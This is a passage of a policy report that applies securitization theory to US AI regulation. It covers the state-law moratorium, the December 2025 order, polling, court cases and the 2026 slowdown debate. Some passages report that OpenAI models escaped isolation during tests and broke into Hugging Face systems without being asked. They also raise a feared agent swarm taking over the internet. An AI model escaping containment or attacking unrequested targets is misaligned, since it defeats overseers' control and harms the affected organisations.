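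Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made some of their safety commitments conditional on what other developers do. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and said it would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

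*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its own models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI responded with more monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin.

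On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The April 2025 clause therefore seems to have remained the current wording that September, when OpenAI had a model at the level where relaxing safeguards would be most dangerous.

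A company that uses such a clause breaks no binding rule, because it wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Legal requirements in California and the European Union now limit that freedom, and OpenAI publishes a separate governance framework to meet them. The clauses are also not race claims in this report's sense, because the competitor could be based in the same country and nobody's survival has to be at stake. Setting out an exception and its conditions in advance is closer to ordinary policy than to emergency action.

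### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". In this view, every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight, so a state should win first and regulate later. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. It does only if three assumptions hold: the lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

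Abiri disputes the first assumption with results from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Methods spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

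This is good evidence that leads were short in that period. But Abiri concedes that giving up oversight "might prove rational" if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. A claim about survival would matter most here, since someone who thinks one year could settle the contest for good does not need a longer lead.

The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri shows that China regulates too, since Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while officials completed a security assessment. But six months is a serious delay in a field where Abiri measures leads in months. Much of the other evidence comes from outside AI. A British testing scheme for financial products cut authorization times by 40%, and the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, which is still most of a year. A survey that Abiri introduces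 as early evidence on AI regulation concerned investors in digital assets. Abiri also grants that bad regulation can be very costly, citing more than $50 billion a year for American banks under the Dodd-Frank Act. The burden of a safety review seems to depend heavily on its design, so the second assumption is unproven rather than false.

Abiri argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then to biological weapons made with AI assistance, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related argument about the armed forces in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which focuses on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. They trace modern thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed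 that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in routine living, with an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

Starr did this during a real arms race, and believed that President Truman was right to use nuclear weapons against Japan. But Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, and use a supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk. They also blame AI safety organizations, because they think talk of existential risk helps to push aside established engineering tests. The armed forces then get unreliable systems whose flaws an adversary can exploit, so speed may weaken the defences it was meant to strengthen.

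Their contrast with the Cold War is slightly oversimplified. Starr's limit applied to power stations, while the American weapons programme exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout from open-air tests. The arms race did lower safety standards in the work closest to the weapons. This makes the Cold War a worse model to follow and gives more reason to worry about military AI.

Dodge and Hochberg give the best reply in defense of speed, which is that rules bind the two sides unequally. They argue that American institutions would enforce an AI agreement against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. Inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing emails. This is a serious objection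 to a treaty, but a weaker one to safety review at home, since a government can learn something useful by testing its own country's models whatever its rival does.

Another case bears more directly on domestic rules. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. If a hostile government had built such a model first, it could have exploited the flaws before anyone repaired them, so even a lead of a few months can be valuable. Yet Anthropic used its lead to hold the model back and give selected defenders access first. An immediate general release would have given attackers the same ability. The case supports developing such a model before a rival does, but it is a poor argument for skipping review before release.

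### Would it have happened anyway?

The Trump administration might well have dropped the same policies if nobody had talked about a race. Its orders and announcements did not claim that national survival was at stake, so it did not need that claim to justify them in public. It is harder to tell whether milder talk of dominance and beating China made a difference.

The change of party in power explains the timing of the policy change better than rivalry with China does, because Biden and Trump both wanted to stay ahead of China. Biden's administration had imposed the reporting duties and written the diffusion rule, yet in his farewell address, which Abiri cites, Biden also insisted that America and not China must lead the world in AI.

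Commercial interest is another explanation, though it is hard to separate from the race. TechRound reports that chip designers and cloud companies lobbied for months against the diffusion rule, warning that it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, which is critical of the industry, says Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their attitude when he brings up China. In 2025, OpenAI and Google complained to the White House about state AI laws, partly on national security grounds.

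This evidence shows that lobbyists believe the argument works, but not that it changed a decision, and Andreessen is not a neutral source. Industry groups have also got their way with more conventional arguments. When they fought California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, they relied heavily on the economic case for unrestricted innovation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

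Commercial interest does not always favour deregulation either. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to build the capacity to test any powerful AI system quickly. By October 2026, OpenAI was using *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to urge governments to "enact safety and security requirements" for developers.

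A better test is to look for cases in which rivalry with China conflicted with business interests, as it did over export controls. New American restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost the chipmaker Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, as Abiri notes, and the government imposed them anyway. Rivalry with China does seem to have influenced that decision independently of business interests, but the decision added a restriction rather than removing one. When officials invoked the race to remove rules, they already had the support of their party and much of the industry, so those cases cannot show how much the argument contributed.

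## Who has to accept the claim, and have they?

The officials who dropped federal AI policies in 2025 mostly needed no one's permission, because the policies belonged to the executive branch. Blocking state AI laws was harder. Supporters failed twice in one year to get Congress to do it, despite warning that state rules would make America lose the AI race with China. President Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order. The episode is useful evidence about audiences because legislators had the power to refuse the proposal and did so.

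### Moral and formal support

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitizing actors seek moral support, mainly from the public, and formal support from the body that can authorize the measure, such as a parliament voting on a war. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, report that Balzacq ranked formal support higher, reasoning that a state can fight without the UN Security Council but not without its own legislature. This rule has exceptions, since American presidents have ordered many air strikes without a vote in Congress.

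Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, used the distinction to explain Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair presented Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a threat. Blair never won the public's moral support, but the House of Commons backed the war by 412 votes to 149, and British troops joined the invasion.

Roe concludes that securitization has two stages. In the "stage of identification", an audience agrees that something is a security issue, and public support helps. In the "stage of mobilization", an audience agrees to extraordinary means, and parliament's consent matters more. An audience can therefore accept that a danger exists and still refuse what a leader wants to do about it.

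Mark Salter, who studies aviation and border security, instead sorts audiences into four settings: popular, elite, technocratic and scientific. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument. A warning about national survival might persuade a cabinet but not a panel of engineers, who would want test results. Wertman and Kaunert recount Salter's example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search large stores of personal data for signs of terrorism. In 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld (elite), the Pentagon's research agency (technocratic) and a review committee (scientific) backed it, but the Senate rejected it and the programme failed.

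Salter counts the Senate as a popular audience, while in Balzacq's scheme it would be a formal one. Both descriptions fit, since senators control funding and also answer to voters. A senator who privately finds a threat convincing may still vote against a measure that constituents dislike.

*Agents without agency*, Côté's synthesis of 32 empirical studies, found that audiences in the case studies help to decide what the threat is and what to do about it, although the theory treats them as passive. These schemes can obscure that role by suggesting that an audience only accepts or rejects a claim. An audience may also accept part of a claim, demand exemptions or make the speaker write a milder proposal, and members of Congress did all of these things with the state AI laws.

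### Telling acceptance from refusal

Critics have long objected that the theory leaves the audience under-specified. Buzan and Wæver's later work on macrosecuritization made this problem worse. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, they described the relevant audiences as very difficult or even impossible to identify. Researchers cannot show that an audience rejected a claim if they cannot identify the audience.

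Wertman and Kaunert add that an analyst can always extend a list like Salter's by one more group, and that such lists do not explain why a leader needs some groups and can ignore others. They propose that an audience matters either because the state's rules require its consent (a legal audience) or because the leader, or the audience itself, believes that its consent is necessary (a political audience). When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops to protect the kingdom, but first obtained a religious ruling from the country's clerics.

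The legal audience is the more useful half of this proposal because an analyst can look up whose consent a measure requires, whereas identifying a political audience requires knowing what the leader was thinking. Rita Floyd would drop the audience altogether, calling it "a normative concept in analytical disguise" that reflects Wæver's view of how politics ought to work. Her objection is somewhat persuasive where leaders act alone. But without an audience, the theory cannot describe a legislature that hears an appeal to security and votes it down.

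For race claims, the legal audience is the best place to start. It accepts a claim if it authorizes the measure and its members give the threat as a reason. It refuses if it has heard the claim and does not authorize the measure. Legislators' reasons matter as much as the vote count, because they may support a bill for its tax cuts or oppose it while agreeing that the rival is dangerous.

### Congress and the ten-year moratorium

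State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and by June, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 new measures. The federal government had no general AI law. On May 22 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a 450-word section that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, as Tuquero (2025) explains in a guide for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The section exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy.

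Supporters usually argued both that companies would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules and that China would benefit. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the campaign in the Senate, said a patchwork of state laws would "cause America to lose the AI race to China". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that letting the states build up a large body of AI law was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance". Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the country was "in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence".

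None of these statements is a race claim in the strict sense. Cruz and Obernolte predicted that America would lose its lead, but did not say it would then lose its independence. They set no deadline, and their request was not unusual, since Congress overrides state laws quite often. The list of endorsements that Cruz's staff published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* is milder still. Of its 11 statements, only the one from the American Innovators Network, a startup group, names China. Most of the others are about compliance costs, investment and American leadership, and none of the others mentions national security. So the Senate's decision tested a weaker argument than the one securitization theory describes.

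The House vote is poor evidence that anyone accepted even this weaker argument. The House gave its formal support with little debate about China. The vote followed party lines on a huge bill, and some members had not noticed the AI section. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on June 3, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there."

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but limits it to budget matters. On June 5 Cruz's committee turned the ban into a funding condition. States that kept enforcing AI laws would lose money from a $42 billion programme to expand broadband. Republicans later described the condition as applying only to an optional $500 million fund. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new text still held the whole $42 billion hostage.

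A group of 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states signed a letter against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, as did groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, bought advertising aimed at conservatives, planning to remind them that Cruz and other figures on the right had once publicly worried about superhuman AI "going rogue".

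Cruz tried to save the provision by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that they discussed cutting the moratorium from ten years to five. Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

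The count exaggerates how united the senators were. Cruz had promoted the provision for weeks, but he also voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Once the deal had collapsed, there was little point in defending the provision. Republicans also had no votes to spare. They passed the whole bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. A few unhappy Republicans could probably have blocked the moratorium even if most of their colleagues liked it.

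Senators objected to the moratorium on state AI laws for several reasons. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed federal protections for children and for privacy. Cantwell wanted a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers". Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that other Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws or disliked the risk to broadband grants.

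None of these reasons depends on denying that America is in a race with China or that it ought to win. In Roe's terms, the senators did not contest the identification of the problem, but they rejected the mobilization. Some critics outside Congress did attack the premise. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the industry, argued that safety rules would not hold the country back, because safer models would earn more trust and wider use. The senators did not need to settle that question. They only had to think that protecting children and consumers mattered more than any speed the moratorium would add. A successful securitization rules out that kind of trade-off.

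### The order of December 2025

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The bill was a more natural place for an argument about China, but they failed again. A draft executive order had leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently held it back while Congress considered the question, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on December 11.

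This order, published in the Federal Register (2025), emphasizes the race more than the president's AI order of January 2025 did. Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". But he did not say that the country would perish without supremacy, and he set no deadline for winning. He wrote that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which is almost the opposite of a warning that time is running out.

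Trump could not cancel a state law by signing an order, and did not try to. The order instead set several officials to work:

- The attorney general was to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to deny the states concerned part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
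- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that would not promise to stop enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws.

White House advisers also had to draft a bill for Congress.

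The broadband condition, which had helped defeat the moratorium in July, returned here almost unchanged. But Trump had also made concessions. The draft bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state governments' own use of AI. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration would not push back on "kids safety", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Children had come first on Blackburn's list of objections. The exemption looks like a response to the July refusal. If so, it supports Côté's view that the audience helps write the policy.

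Congress, the legal audience, had refused the administration's claim, and the order could not supply what Congress had withheld. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union in effect treated this as a failure to securitize the issue, saying that Trump was doubling down on a policy that Congress had rejected "not once, but twice". But the administration may have just turned to a different audience, since the order also put the question to judges, regulators and state governments, each of which could deliver part of what it wanted.

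The second description is closer, but these new audiences did not have to believe in the race. A judge asks whether a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with a federal rule. A governor may give up an AI law to keep a broadband grant and still think the talk of China is nonsense. The administration had moved from an audience it needed to persuade to several that it could sue, instruct or pay. It also kept asking Congress for a law, so it had not claimed the right to act without one.

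### A year later

By late November 2026 the administration still had no statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main attempts in the previous year to override state laws: the order, legislative recommendations the White House issued in March, and a policy statement the FTC proposed in July. Under the FTC's theory, a federal regulatory scheme overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

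The administration's clearest gain came in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, which Trump singled out for criticism in the December order. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

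The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they cannot fully explain the change, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, months before the order. Local businesses had complained about the law from the beginning. Whatever the causes, the state weakened its own rules by an ordinary vote.

The proposals in Congress became narrower. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It applied to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The two members also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States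 could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the original moratorium ever had.

In 2025 Obernolte warned of Chinese dominance to support a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Eighteen months later he was co-sponsoring a bill that his Democratic partner was rewriting to protect the stricter state laws. The race had not ended, and he may not have changed his mind about China, but he needed Democratic votes and had to bargain for them, as legislators do in normal politics.

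### What the public thinks

Public opinion can give the claim moral support at most, but senators pay attention to it. In May 2025 the polling firm Echelon Insights and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, surveyed 1,022 voters. Tuquero reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. Both are majorities even after allowing for the margin of error, which is about three percentage points for a sample that size. Neither figure measures how much of a lead over China the voters would give up to keep the rules.

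Gallup put a trade-off to people more directly that spring, in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eighty percent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

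That is a lopsided result, and the partner organization had no obvious interest in producing it. Still, "more slowly" is a mild way to describe the downside. A securitizing actor would say that slower development means living under Chinese power, and some of the 80% might answer differently if they believed it. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting rules in general, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would defend a particular testing requirement after hearing that it had delayed an American model by six months.

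Both surveys measured opinion without trying to change it, so they cannot show whether the race argument persuades the public. That would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions of a question. One group might read only about a proposed safety test. Another would also read that China is catching up commercially, and a third that China could soon use AI to dominate the United States. If support for the test fell only in the third group, the claim about survival would be what persuaded people. If it fell equally in the second and third, the claim about ordinary competition would be enough to persuade them, and securitization theory would add little to the explanation.

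Even a large effect would need careful interpretation, because people in an experiment usually hear one side, once, and answer straight away. In the moratorium debate, voters heard arguments about China from one camp and about children from the other.

### Judges and allies

Courts are a legal audience that can stop a measure after every other audience has accepted it. We have so far learned little from the state-law cases about how judges regard the race. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. The Justice Department backed the company in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Its support is in tension with Sacks's assurance about child safety, since such tools can produce images of minors as easily as of adults.

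On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found that the balance of interests favoured the state "heavily", citing its interest in protecting the public from sexualized images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed. The company had based its case on freedom of speech, so the judge did not rule on competition with China.

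A California case is more revealing about claims of national security, although it too did not concern the race. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the label did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government during contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The Copenhagen authors decline to judge whether a threat is genuine, but this judge did so and ruled against the government despite its authority on security. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, so other cases may end differently.

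Allied governments don't decide American law, but the United States has wanted them to loosen their own. Abiri cites an account of American pressure on allies to deregulate, and JD Vance made the case to them in person at the Paris summit in February 2025. Like the United States, Britain declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 other countries signed it, including France, India and China.

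In April 2025 the European Commission committed the EU to becoming "a global leader" in AI and stressed the need to be more competitive. European officials can pursue that economic goal without believing that China threatens Europe's survival. Allies have been readier to act on American warnings when the measure restricted China. Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, after Washington pressed them to. These few cases suggest that an ally may accept a threat as a reason for export controls but not for relaxing its own safety rules.

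### Distant capabilities and familiar products

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) divides advanced AI into commercial systems that the public uses ("low") and state systems for defence and intelligence ("high"), and expects audiences to accept securitizing claims more readily about the second kind. The argument draws on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant things in abstract terms and familiar things in concrete detail. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can check a warning about it against experience, but almost nobody can do that with a rival's secret military system, so an alarming description of it meets less resistance.

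Max adds three conditions that could move commercial AI into the high category. AI might become capable enough to make a decisive military advantage seem plausible. Governments might move development into classified programmes, so people would lose the everyday experience that makes them sceptical. A hostile international climate might also make audiences more willing to believe in threats. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but the fight over state laws provides a rough test.

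Much of that fight fits the prediction. The 2025 moratorium would have covered laws on things people encounter in daily life. Tuquero found that most of the AI laws states had already passed dealt with subjects such as health care, elections, employment and crime. Cantwell defended state action on robocalls and deepfakes, and Blackburn spoke of children. A general warning about China did poorly against such examples. Since then, sponsors of new proposals have exempted one familiar subject after another. The FRONTIER Act mainly targets duties on developers, such as audits and incident reports. Few voters will ever come across these duties, which are also the closest thing in state law to a safety review.

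However, the same pattern has a simpler explanation. Developers sell the same model in every state, so a single national rule for them makes sense whether or not the US is competing with China. Trahan's version would also replace the weaker state rules with a federal minimum, so developers would still be regulated. And laws that protect children have organized defenders in every state, while rules on incident reporting have few.

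Other evidence counts against Max's mechanism. Many leading AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If close experience made people sceptical of grand warnings, AI researchers should be the hardest audience to alarm, and Max does expect practitioners to see gradual progress and manageable risks. The statement was about AI itself and not a rival state, but it was as abstract and sweeping as any warning officials have made about China.

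Total Information Awareness poses another problem for the theory. It was a technical defence programme that almost no one had experienced directly, so on Max's account senators should have been easy to persuade, but they rejected it. A defender could reply that the programme felt close because it would have searched Americans' own records, but almost any case can be called near or distant once the outcome is known. To test the prediction, researchers would have to classify cases before they know the outcomes. For example, they could give two groups the same warning about China, ask one about waiving safety tests for a children's chatbot and the other about waiving them for a military planning system, and compare the answers.

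## How did the claim fare when AI company leaders called for a slowdown?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and asked the government to help slow it down. President Trump refused, mainly because he wanted to stay ahead of China. In the earlier fight over state laws, people who invoked the race faced opponents worried about children and consumers. This time the opponents also warned of a threat to security, and several of them ran the companies that Trump expected to win the race.

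### From petition to refusal

The call for a slowdown started among employees. In late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company could risk slowing down alone.

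On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

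Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on September 12 with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

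He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei that day. Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

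Trump responded on September 13 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day, he phoned a conference where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking and called the fears "a hoax" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

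Members of Congress had proposed many bills, but none had majority support. Two members wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, and two others wanted every powerful model to have a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

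### Two security claims

| | Call for a slowdown | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Amodei and other company heads, Coxon and other employees | Trump, Johnson and the investor David Sacks |
| Referent object | Humanity, though Amodei's dated forecast concerns the internet and the economy | American leadership in AI |
| Threat | AI systems that escape human control | China taking the lead |
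| Proposed measure | Outside evaluators, shared limits on speed, coordination abroad | No moratorium, with companies policing themselves |
| Audience | The US government, rival companies and the public | Voters, Congress and the companies |

Amodei's essay comes closer to a securitizing move than any of the four texts from 2021 to 2025 that failed the three-question test. He set a deadline and described a very large threat, but it is less clear that the threat was to survival, because a country could recover from losing the internet for a while. He wrote that the damage would grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails, but he did not say how far. Coxon went further, warning that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

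The essay departs most from the theory's typical pattern in its remedy. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, whose work has no enemy to defeat and no end date. This is riskification, although he added a deadline, which riskification normally lacks.

Trump's remark meets the test less well. "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests that the loser loses everything, but he did not say what China would do if it won or when it would be too late to stop it from winning. Johnson warned only of losing an "edge".

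The US government was also the main audience for the call for a slowdown, since Amodei wanted its support for coordination and Trump could veto any law. In Roe's terms, the senators who rejected the moratorium on state laws in 2025 accepted that the race mattered but refused the measure. Trump refused at the earlier stage of identification, because he called the danger a hoax and so denied that there was anything to act on.

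Some other Republicans did not follow him. Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep that moratorium, disputed the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to lead the writing of the rules. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*).

### The companies change position

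AI companies had used the race argument themselves. OpenAI and Google cited national security in opposing state AI laws in 2025, and Amodei had argued for building advanced AI partly because of China. He repeated this argument in the September essay, writing that not building the technology might put it in the hands of "authoritarian powers". As recently as January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had criticized people who called for "extreme actions" on AI in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

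He attributes the change to new evidence. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system behaves. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so an extra year or two would be worth having. His answer is reasonable and can be checked against events, since OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

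Amodei still made the race argument. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led their rivals in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. If the American lead were eight months, for example, this reasoning would allow a six-month delay but not a ten-month one. Amodei therefore treats rivalry with China as a limit on how much to slow down, while Trump treated it in his remarks as a reason to reject a slowdown altogether.

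### An appeal to keep things as they are

In the Copenhagen School's typical case, a speaker appeals to survival to escape a rule. Trump had no such rule to escape, because federal law did not require safety review of AI models. An order he had signed in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review new ones. To keep this arrangement, he needed only continued inaction from Congress.

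This time, those calling for a slowdown needed the exception. Amodei's second step would have competitors agree on how fast to develop their products, which competition law may forbid. He conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

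A waiver would suspend a rule that normally binds these companies, so it is the closest either side came to proposing an extraordinary measure. It is a mild one because Amodei asked the government for permission, whereas a securitizing actor in the full sense claims a right to act without it.

On a strict reading, Trump and Johnson were making an ordinary appeal to keep existing policy. A good objection is that the word "China" may invoke a threat by itself, as "dikes" does in the Netherlands. Americans may have accepted China as a threat years earlier, so that Trump needed only four words to remind them. In that case he would have been drawing on a past securitization to protect the policies it had produced.

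One test is whether the speakers still permitted trade-offs. Johnson treated China as a sufficient reason to reject a moratorium, without asking how long it would last or how large the American lead was. But he also said the companies should slow down if they wanted to, and Sacks told them he would support such a decision. Someone who believed the nation's survival depended on speed could not leave the choice to a few executives. Sacks may have been calling a bluff, but Johnson made the same point twice. Both men seem to have objected more to the government imposing a slowdown than to the slowdown itself, which is a familiar position in normal politics.

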